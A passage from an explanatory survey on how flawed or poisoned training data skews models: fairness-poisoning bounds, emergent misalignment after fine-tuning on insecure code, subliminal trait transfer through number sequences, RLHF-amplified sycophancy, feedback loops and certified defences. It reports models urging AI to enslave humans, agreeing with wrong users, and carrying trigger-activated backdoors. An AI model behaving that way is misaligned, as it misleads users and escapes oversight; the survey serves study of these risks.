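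Let P₀ be the share of the smaller group and P₁ the share of the larger one. For every learner there is some problem in which, with a probability of at least one half, the attacker adds at least

α / (2 × P₀ × P₁ × (1 − α))

to the demographic parity gap, up to a maximum of 1. Accuracy falls at the same time by at least α/(1 − α), unless the smaller group is extremely small. (Kearns and Li had already shown, without any fairness requirement, that a loss of this order is unavoidable.) In other problems the learner returns a classifier with the best possible accuracy, yet the attacker still adds α/(2 × P₀) to the gap. With α = 1%, these bounds are:

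| Share of smaller group | Added gap, with about 1 point of accuracy lost | Added gap, with no accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 10% | 5.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 5% | 10.6 points | 10.0 points |
| 2% | 25.8 points | 25.0 points |
| 1% | 51.0 points | 50.0 points |

The harm is greater for smaller groups because an attacker who controls a fixed share of the whole dataset can put all the poisoned records into one group. One percent of 10,000 records is 100. If the attacker labels all 100 as members of a 5% minority, they make up about 17% of that group's records. In a group that makes up half of the data, they would be only 2%. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) gives the general limit. An attacker who controls a share α of the dataset can shift a given classifier's apparent rate of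 positive answers for a group by at most α / ((1 − α) × r + α), where r is the group's share of the clean data.

Equal opportunity is more vulnerable to poisoning because it depends only on group members with a positive label. If a minority group makes up 5% of the data and 40% of its members have a positive label, those members are only 2% of the data. With 1% of the data poisoned (α = 1%), Konstantinov and Lampert's bound is then an added gap of 25 percentage points.

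The proof uses two possible populations that differ only in two rare kinds of case. In one population, the first kind belongs to the minority and deserves a positive answer, and the second belongs to the majority and does not. In the other population, the groups and correct answers are swapped. The attacker adds cases with the wrong group and label until data from both populations look the same. The learner then has to pick a classifier without being able to tell the two populations apart, however much data it has.

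This is a worst case. In the proof's example, with α = 1% and a 5% minority, even the better classifier has a gap of 89 points, which the attacker raises to 100. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer would have no gap under any attack, but it is not among the classifiers allowed in the proof. Konstantinov and Lampert also show that, with enough data, some learners keep the damage within a constant factor of these bounds, so the dependence on group size is not an artefact of the proof.

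### Random answers as a partial remedy

Blum and colleagues asked how much accuracy a learner must lose if it has to satisfy a fairness criterion on corrupted data. They allow a classifier to follow its usual rule with probability 1 − p and otherwise to answer "positive" with probability q, using different values for each group. The unavoidable loss then depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Accuracy loss |
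|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Θ(α) |
| Equal opportunity | Θ(√α) |
| Equalised odds | Ω(1) |

Θ(α) means the loss is proportional to α, apart from constant factors. Ω(1) means the loss does not shrink towards zero, however small α becomes. Equalised odds requires different groups to receive positive answers at equal rates, both among people who deserve one and among people who do not.

Demographic parity can be maintained with little loss of accuracy because it doesn't matter who receives the extra positive answers. If an attacker controls 1% of the training data (α = 1%) and a minority group makes up 5% of the population, the attacker can shift the group's apparent rate of positive answers by up to 17 percentage points. The learner can compensate by changing roughly 17% of the group's answers at random, which is only 0.8% of all answers. The fraction of all answers that must change never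 exceeds α, whatever the group's size.

Under equal opportunity, the extra positive answers help only if they go to people with a positive label, and the learner may be unable to tell who those people are. The worst case is a group whose share is about √α, or 10% if α is 1%. The attacker then controls about a tenth of the group's data and can move its apparent rate by roughly ten percentage points. The learner must either make the large group's rate match, which lowers accuracy by about √α, or accept poor accuracy on the small group, which lowers overall accuracy by about as much.

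Blum and colleagues present these rates as an improvement on Konstantinov and Lampert, whom they credit with showing a constant loss of accuracy. But Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem gives an accuracy loss of order α and an unfairness that can be constant. Random answers do not remove that unfairness, because they make the classifier meet the criterion on the corrupted data. Its treatment of real people can still be off by as much as the attacker shifted the group's apparent rate. The accuracy loss can also fall mostly on the minority, as in the loan example.

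### Protection or lever

A fairness constraint, imposed during training, requires the model to meet such a criterion. It can let an attacker harm people whose data are clean. Blum and colleagues show this for predictive parity, which requires positive answers to be correct equally often in both groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data, and the attacker plants a copy of each member with the opposite label. Positive answers about this group are then correct at most half the time, and the constraint forces positive answers about the other 99% to be wrong just as often. Without the constraint, a model that treated the groups separately would limit the damage to the small group.

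The same kind of constraint can also correct for biased data. Konstantinov and Lampert cite work by Blum and Stangl in which fairness constraints cancel the effects of corruption, under specific assumptions about the bias. For example, suppose careless officials mislabelled a random half of the minority applicants who repaid, recording them as defaulters. The other half are still a representative sample, so the model's approval rate among them is close to its rate among all minority applicants who repaid. A constraint that equalises this rate across groups therefore enforces real equal opportunity despite the false labels.

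An attacker would choose deliberately which applicants to mislabel. They could mislabel only those with the strongest files, leaving an unrepresentative sample, and the constraint would then equalise the wrong rate. Demographic parity is safer against this attack because it ignores the labels, but an attacker who can add people or change their recorded group can distort it too. Whether a constraint helps therefore depends on how the errors arose, which may be impossible to tell from the corrupted data alone.

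## How a narrow flaw in the data spreads to other behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad example can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. The model also picks up behaviour that appears nowhere in the data, whereas the poisoned models described so far mostly learned what the planted examples showed, such as a wrong label or a particular command.

### Six thousand insecure answers

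Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and published further experiments in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They call it emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with human values, and researchers call an ability emergent when it appears only in larger or more capable models.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability. The requests did not mention security, and the code contained no comments. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In some, the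 model claimed that AI should enslave humans, recommended crimes or praised Nazi ideology.

A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. According to the article's supplement, the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30, and discarded answers with coherence scores below 50. They also chose the questions for this test, so the 20% does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

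Three control models showed no similar change. One was trained on secure code. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The third was trained to comply with harmful requests and did so, but it did not give harmful answers to harmless questions. The insecure-code model, by contrast, usually still refused harmful requests. Because the second control used the same code, insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the implied intent matters, since slipping a vulnerability into someone's program is malicious in a way that supplying one on request is not.

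### Which models and which data

The effect varied greatly between models. After the same training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini gave almost none and GPT-3.5 very few. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect in the original experiments was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more susceptible.

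Small models can also be affected, however. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Misalignment rates were 17–28% in the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 25–35% in the one with 27 billion. The weak effect in GPT-4o-mini may therefore be due as much to the use of insecure code as training data as to the model's size.

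Many other kinds of data have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write wrong answers to questions about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any one of these sets made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for instance, it suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to catch by reading the data, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

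The insecure-code models also gave misaligned answers more often when the answer format resembled their training data. The rate rose when Betley and colleagues asked them to answer in the form of Python code, even in models that had shown no misalignment before.

### A general trait as the cheaper solution

The fine-tuning data fit at least two rules, a narrow one to write insecure code and a general one to give harmful answers to everyone. The data include no harmless answers to other questions, which would count against the general rule. According to the leading explanation, the general rule is also easier to learn, because the model already has a representation of harmful characters from pretraining and fine-tuning only has to strengthen it.

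The earlier model of an easy cue and a hard feature gives a rough idea of how this could work. Suppose one feature stands for harmful answers in general and another for harmful answers to coding requests only. At first, a harmful answer to any request has a score of −5, which is a probability of 0.7%. Training then raises the probability on coding requests to 80%. As before, each feature's contribution to that rise is proportional to the square of its strength. Only the general feature's contribution carries over to other requests.

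| Strength of general feature relative to narrow one | Its share of the rise | Probability of harmful answer to other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 80% | 53% |

The strengths are invented, but the pattern resembles the experiments. Misalignment on other questions is less frequent than the trained behaviour, and it depends heavily on how well the model already represents the general trait.

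Some behavioural evidence supports the account. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and a grader scores them. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify and probably already represented in the model.

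### Evidence from inside the models

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen the most. They then strengthened or weakened these features while the model was answering, a method called steering.

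Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Such a character sometimes appeared in the reasoning models' written reasoning, in one case as a "bad boy" persona.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their open models. In the 27-billion-parameter model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than in any of their fine-tuning runs. Strengthening features picked at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect, so the result is not just a side effect of disturbing the network. But weakening the features that best induced misalignment did not always reduce it. These experiments show that a feature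 can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning caused it through that feature.

Fine-tuning also weakens some features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reactivating several of the weakened features made misaligned models behave well again. This gives some support to the rival account in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training.

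Erosion cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training. The second result is less clear. The base model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task, where insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart.

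### How general is the general trait?

Li and colleagues argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data, not a switch to an evil persona. For each of 822 prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of the prompt and the average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful when this distance was greater. The average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The relationship is probably weaker for single prompts, because they averaged answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network.

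Three other results from the same work count against a single persona:

- Rewriting the training data in another format, such as medical advice as code, roughly halved the misalignment rate.
- The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar in models trained on medical and on financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but unrelated in models trained on medical advice and on insecure code (−0.04).
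- Removing a medical model's own misalignment direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

When Li and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had no consistent relationship with distance. This is strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces one character with another in every context. It is weaker evidence against the easier-solution account, since training could strengthen several broad traits, each most active in contexts that resemble the data. Distance predicts where the misalignment appears, but it does not explain why training on bad car advice affects answers about robbing banks.

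Some results are hard to explain with either account. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Woodruff that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment. A taste in music harms nobody, so it is not obvious why a model would fit such data by learning a general rule of giving harmful answers.

### How much bad data it takes

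Every training example in the insecure-code experiments was bad. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones. According to Betley and colleagues' account of that work, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. By contrast, a few hundred examples in a huge dataset can be enough to create a backdoor. This difference makes sense if the model is learning a general trait. Ordinary good answers contradict such a trait, but they don't counteract a backdoor because they never contain its trigger.

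The 75% threshold is specific to that experiment and may not hold for other data. Stopping training early is not a simple fix either, because in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the insecure-code models began to differ from the others in misalignment after about 40 training steps, while their performance on the coding task was still improving.

Further training on benign examples quickly reverses the effect. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 200 benign examples, about a thirtieth of the number of insecure examples. Benign examples from an unrelated domain also helped. Based on the model with two features, the reason may be that a strong general feature is as easy to weaken as it was to strengthen.

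A model can score well on the usual questions and still be misaligned. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when a trigger was present, and Li and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues on how common remedies can hide misalignment so that it appears only in particular contexts.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Data can pass on a flaw even when they look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues described how one model can acquire a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to it, and they extended the work in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

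Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs containing nothing but numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no comparable effect.

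Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code, and Cloud and colleagues removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of the open questions, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. When the student was trained instead on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8%, even though a filter had removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned.

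Cloud and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this transfer occurs in any neural network. For squared error, the argument runs as follows:

1. Teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher takes a small training step, ε × Δ, where Δ is the direction that lowers its own loss, for example a loss that favours owls.
2. This changes the teacher's output on any input x by approximately ε × J(x)Δ. The matrix J(x) contains the sensitivity of each output to each weight.
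3. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs. Gradient descent moves its weights in proportion to the average of ε × J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ over the inputs.
4. Multiplying the student's movement by the teacher's, weight by weight, and adding up the products gives a number proportional to ε × the average of |J(x)Δ|². A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher.

Unless that number is exactly zero, a small enough step also lowers the teacher's loss for the student. The inputs can be about anything.

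Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its preference for owls depends on w₁, and its output on number sequences is w₁ + w₂. Learning to prefer owls raises the teacher's w₁ by 0.1, so its number output also rises by 0.1. The student matches that output by raising both weights by 0.05, and so acquires half of the teacher's new preference without seeing a question about animals.

Now suppose the student's number output is w₂ − w₁. Training it to match the same rise lowers w₁ by 0.05, which weakens its preference for owls. The same weight change can affect the outputs of networks with different starting weights differently, so imitation on one task need not have the same side effects on another.

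The experiments fit this explanation. Transfer between different models mostly failed, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point. It also failed when Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in the student's prompt instead of training it on them. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened transfer. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, transfer worked for only a few animals, for unknown reasons.

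The theorem covers a single small training step on the teacher's complete, unfiltered outputs, whereas the language models took many steps on filtered samples. The theorem also does not predict the size of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, and their theorem does not depend on LoRA, so the LoRA explanation is more plausible for language models than for neural networks in general.

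### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nearly all of this evidence comes from deliberate fine-tuning on model-written data. Pretraining data are far more mixed, and harmless text would greatly outnumber any one kind of bad example. If a threshold anything like 75% applied to pretraining, a small amount of insecure code on the web would not make a model broadly misaligned.

Human-written text also seems less effective than model-written text at causing emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misalignment features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did, even in models other than the one that wrote them. Subliminal learning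 probably does not explain this, since it mostly fails between different models. The question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing probably matters more. Wang and colleagues likewise found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

These tests added web text to finished models, so they do not show what the same documents do during pretraining. If the persona account is right, such documents still matter, because the model would have first learned to represent villains from them. Later fine-tuning could then strengthen a trait that pretraining had left mostly inactive.

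Subliminal learning is less likely to affect a model pretrained from new random weights, because that model does not share a starting point with any models that generated its training text. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on the outputs of another model built from the same base.

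## How preference training and model-written data compound a skew

Most chat models go through preference training, a stage of post-training that pushes a model towards answers people like. A slight preference among the people who judge the answers can become a large skew in the model. The skew can grow further if the model's output ends up in the training data of later models.

### From a slight preference to a lopsided model

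In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give every answer a score, called its reward. It usually assumes that people prefer one answer to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the two rewards. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise

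average reward − b × average of ln(new probability / original probability)

with both averages taken over the new model's answers. The second average is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and b is the weight of this penalty.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means that reward − b × ln(new probability / original probability) must be the same for every answer. Setting it equal for two answers whose rewards differ by d gives

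new odds = original odds × exp(d/b)

The same holds for two types of answer if every answer of one type has a reward d higher than every answer of the other. With d = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and an even split becomes 88:12. (A low decoding temperature, by contrast, leaves an even split even.)

A reward difference of 0.1 means that people prefer the first type of answer in only 52.5% of comparisons. The table shows how often a model that started from an even split would give that type.

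| Comparisons won by the popular type | b = 1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 52.5% | 62% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 99.97% |

At b = 1, the model reproduces the judges' split, and at any smaller b it exaggerates that split. In the last row, the 40% minority nearly disappears. *BA-DPO* (2026) cites an analysis showing that RLHF can cause such "preference collapse" when annotators disagree.

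The value of b means little without the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing b by it. Real training also falls short of the optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* that a model's early response to a changed reward did not depend on b, and that the response levelled off at about half of what the theory implies. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

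### Length and formatting

Reward models tend to score long and heavily formatted answers too highly. Length can be useful, so *One Bias After Another* (2026) counts a difference in reward as length bias only if length causes it when correctness stays the same.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a reward model called FsfairX on pairs of answers with a known winner. It picked the better answer 95% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 78% of the time when it was shorter. They also used three reward models to choose the preferred answers for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Training made the models' answers 11% to 28% longer. Some of the extra length was probably useful, because the answers also won more comparisons in a test that corrects for length. But training with the two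 reward models that had almost no accuracy gap between long and short winners also lengthened answers, so a good result on such a benchmark does not rule out an effect on the trained model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, also describes answers growing longer during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without becoming correspondingly more useful.

Wang and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the reward causes such changes. They made eight versions of a reward model that changed the scores for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, plus a control version that left these scores alone. Before training, they forecast how each edit would change the answers, using the covariance between a feature and the change in reward among answers to the same prompt. If an edit raises the reward more for answers with more headings, headings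 should become more common. After 200 training steps, all 20 forecasts that agreed across six starting models had correctly predicted the direction of change.

Those 20 forecasts exclude two of the eight edited reward models, which rewarded summaries more and headings less. With these two, 48% and 30% of answers hit the length limit. Correcting one bias can evidently strengthen another. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

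### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training increases it. Rewards vary within each type of answer, so they replace exp(d/b) with a ratio of averages:

average of exp(reward/b) over agreeing answers / average of exp(reward/b) over correcting answers

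Sycophancy grows on a given prompt if this ratio is above 1. Because the exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards, a few highly rewarded agreeing answers can push the ratio above 1 even when agreeing answers have the lower average reward. Suppose correcting answers all have a reward of 0.05, while 95% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5% have 0.3. The average reward for agreeing is then only 0.015, but with b = 0.05 the ratio is 7.8, and a model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 89% of the time.

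The effect also depends on the model's initial chance of agreeing. The same factor of 7.8 raises a 1% chance to only 7%.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several answers per prompt from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the selected one sycophantic more often on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less often on the others. Preference training can thus reduce sycophancy if corrections receive higher rewards, but the RLHF-trained model they tested was more sycophantic overall than it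 had been before RLHF.

The skew in the reward comes from the people who compare the answers. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. They also suspect, but did not test, that sycophancy grows more when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the misconception in the prompt.

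Opinions can become more lopsided in post-training too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) finds that models trained on a mixture of opinions express the majority view more often than it appears in the mixture. This happened even on examples from the training data, so it was not a failure to generalise. Letting the models reason before they answered reduced the effect.

### When outputs become training data

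People publish model-written text and use models to label photographs, and developers later collect both as training data. Such data can carry traits that no reader would notice, as subliminal learning shows, but ordinary errors are enough to start a feedback loop.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed a loop in which the dataset grows each round by m examples that people have labelled and k that the latest model has labelled. A new model then trains on everything collected so far. They assume that each model's predictions are at most δ more skewed than its training data, and that δ does not grow with the dataset. The skew then never exceeds that of the original human data by more than

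δ × (m + k) / m

This limit is the point at which the new training data are no more skewed than the previous data. Suppose the training data exceed the original skew by s, and the model adds δ. A share k/(m + k) of the new examples has the model's skew, so on average the new examples exceed the original skew by (s + δ) × k/(m + k). This equals s when s = δ × k/m. The model's own excess, s + δ, is then δ × (m + k)/m.

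If people label half of the new examples, the loop can at most double δ, the skew that a single model adds. If they label a fifth, the loop can multiply δ by at most five, and if they label none, there is no limit. The loop is therefore stable if δ is small and people keep adding labels. δ is small for models that reproduce the proportions in their data, but may not be for models that always give the most likely answer.

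Taori and Hashimoto tested this with a classifier that behaves like a sampler, on a set of images half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of predicted dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled 50%. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset had grown tenfold.

The result was much worse on the imSitu photographs. In activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. Most of the increase came from the first model. The loop added only 5 to 7 points, partly because the share could rise by at most 10.

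They also had a small language model, GPT-2, complete sentences, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average number per completion had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. The beam-search result exceeded the limit they had predicted. They estimated δ from the first model alone, which can understate it. Their analysis also assumes that only the labels change, but a model that writes whole documents also changes the inputs.

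### How rare cases disappear

Even a model that reproduces its data perfectly on average can lose rare cases. Suppose one biography in 1,000 describes a male midwife, and each new model learns only from 1,000 biographies sampled from the previous one. The first sample contains no male midwife with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%. In that case, a model that reproduces its data exactly will never write about one again. The chance that male midwives have disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. In other runs they become more common by chance, so their average share over many runs stays at one in 1,000. A limit on average skew, like Taori and Hashimoto's, therefore does not guarantee that rare cases survive in any single run.

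In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues called the wider process "model collapse". As models train on the output of earlier models, they lose improbable events and drift away from the original data. Sampling rules that discard unlikely words would make those events disappear faster.

### Five rounds of biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, claim that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. The model then generated a new set of biographies and trained on it, and they repeated this for five rounds. They generated text in two ways:

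- In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. On average, it wrote about half of the resulting text.
- In few-shot generation, it saw three human biographies from a profession and wrote a new one.

The table shows the results when the same model kept training from round to round. The gap is the equal opportunity gap between men and women in recognising their professions, given in percentage points as the root mean square over all professions. The SOFA score measures how unevenly the model assigns probabilities to stereotyped statements about different gender identities. Lower perplexity is better, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

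| Text | Round | Gap | SOFA | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 13.2 | 0.509 | 16.1 | 42.1% |
| Seeded | 1 | 15.8 | 0.649 | 13.6 | 42.0% |
| | 2 | 15.4 | 0.758 | 12.8 | 39.5% |
| | 3 | 15.9 | 0.829 | 12.1 | 35.5% |
| | 4 | 20.4 | 0.895 | 11.5 | 33.8% |
| | 5 | 19.4 | 1.020 | 10.6 | 32.1% |
| Few-shot | 1 | 16.4 | 0.510 | 13.9 | 40.6% |
| | 2 | 18.8 | 0.783 | 12.6 | 38.8% |
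| | 3 | 15.6 | 0.791 | 11.8 | 29.2% |
| | 4 | 13.9 | 0.742 | 11.5 | 26.9% |
| | 5 | 13.5 | 0.714 | 11.3 | 24.6% |

The first round supports the claim, especially with seeded text, where the gap widened by 2.7 points and MMLU barely changed. After that, MMLU fell steadily, so a developer who monitored it would have noticed a problem by the second or third round. In the few-shot runs, the gap shrank again after round 2 and ended close to where it started. The models had hardly recovered, though, since MMLU had fallen to chance level for four options and the SOFA score was still well above where it began.

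Perplexity improved throughout, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training text. Model-written text is often more predictable than human text, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model had not degraded.

In the control run, the model kept training on the human biographies alone, and its MMLU score fell to 34.6% after four further rounds, almost as low as the 33.8% with seeded text. Most of the decline in the seeded runs therefore seems to come from repeated training on a narrow kind of text, whoever wrote it. But the gap stayed between 11 and 13 points in the control run, so its widening in the seeded runs seems to come from the model-written text.

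In a second set of runs, each round restarted training from an earlier copy of the model, and only the generated text carried over. With seeded text, the gap jumped to 17.5 points in the first round while MMLU stayed at 42.2%. This is the best evidence for the claimed order. But the gap then fluctuated between 14.2 and 18.3 points, so the skew did not clearly compound.

These results come from one very small model and have no error bars, and some of the numbers behind the gap are erratic. For fashion models, the difference between men and women swung from −21 to +24 points between the last two rounds of the seeded run in the table. The trend for nurses was more consistent. The model recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male ones at the start, and 43 points more often after five rounds.

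### How much human data limits the drift

In each round, Proskurina and colleagues discarded the previous round's text, and they never mixed in complete human biographies. They cite work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues showing that keeping enough human data can prevent or weaken model collapse. This is consistent with Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, where skew grew less when people labelled more of the data.

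It is unclear whether such loops already make commercial models more biased. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that many biases have grown from one model generation to the next, and that users adopt a model's biases and pass them on in new data. The paper is an opinion piece, and one author owns shares in a company that sells debiasing. Successive models also differ in size, data and training method, so the biases could have grown without a loop. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that traits rarely grew when models repeatedly trained on text from their predecessors. It names preference training as a plausible exception, because users who favour a trait can push each new model further towards it.

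The odds formula gives a rough estimate of how much human data would help in that case. Suppose the human data are evenly split between two types of answer, each new model first learns the exact split in its training data, and preference training then multiplies the odds by 7.4. The first model gives the favoured answer 88% of the time. If each later model learns only from the output of the one before, the share rises to 98% and then 99.8%. If half of each later model's training data are human, the share settles at about 95%, and if 90% are human, at about 90%. Human data can thus prevent most of the further increase in later models, but not the initial rise from 50% to 88% caused by preference training.

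## What certified training guarantees, and its limits

Any training method will fail if enough of the training examples are malicious. In an early result of learning theory, Kearns and Li proved that, in the worst case, no learner can in general get its error rate below e if each example has a probability of e/(1 + e) or more of being malicious. For an error rate below 5%, that probability must be less than 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

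The proof constructs two possible worlds that produce the same data. Suppose a spam filter learns from 10,000 messages, and payment reminders make up 5% of normal mail. In the first world all payment reminders are spam, and in the second none are. The adversary controls 4.8% of the messages, or about 476. Among the other 9,524 messages, 5% are payment reminders, which is again 476, and these have correct labels. The adversary adds 476 payment reminders with the wrong label. In either world, the learner then sees 476 reminders labelled spam and 476 labelled not spam, and more data of the same kind would not break the tie. Whichever label the filter gives to payment reminders, it is wrong about all of them in one of the two worlds, and so about 5% of the mail. (A filter that tossed a coin for each reminder would be wrong about 2.5% of the mail in both worlds, but the theorem concerns classifiers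 with fixed answers.)

The limit, like Konstantinov and Lampert's bounds for fair learning, applies to a learner that must handle every problem of a given type, and some problems are easier to protect.

### Why a low average error does not rule out a backdoor

By this argument, an adversary with 0.1% of the data can force an error rate of only about 0.1%. But even a training method that kept the damage that low would not rule out a backdoor, because the error rate is an average over normal inputs, which almost never contain the trigger. If one normal input in a million contains it, a backdoor that makes the model fail on every triggered input raises the error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. After deployment, the attacker can still make the model fail at will by supplying the trigger.

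The same averaging hid most of the harm to minority applicants in the loan example. In general, if a model's average error is at most e, its error on a kind of input that makes up a share t of normal data can be as high as e/t, capped at 100%.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) distinguishes guarantees on average accuracy from certificates for single inputs. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change the model's answer to a given input. The threat model usually limits how many training examples the attacker can add, remove or alter.

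### A vote among models that share no data

Levine and Feizi obtain certificates by training many models on separate parts of the data:

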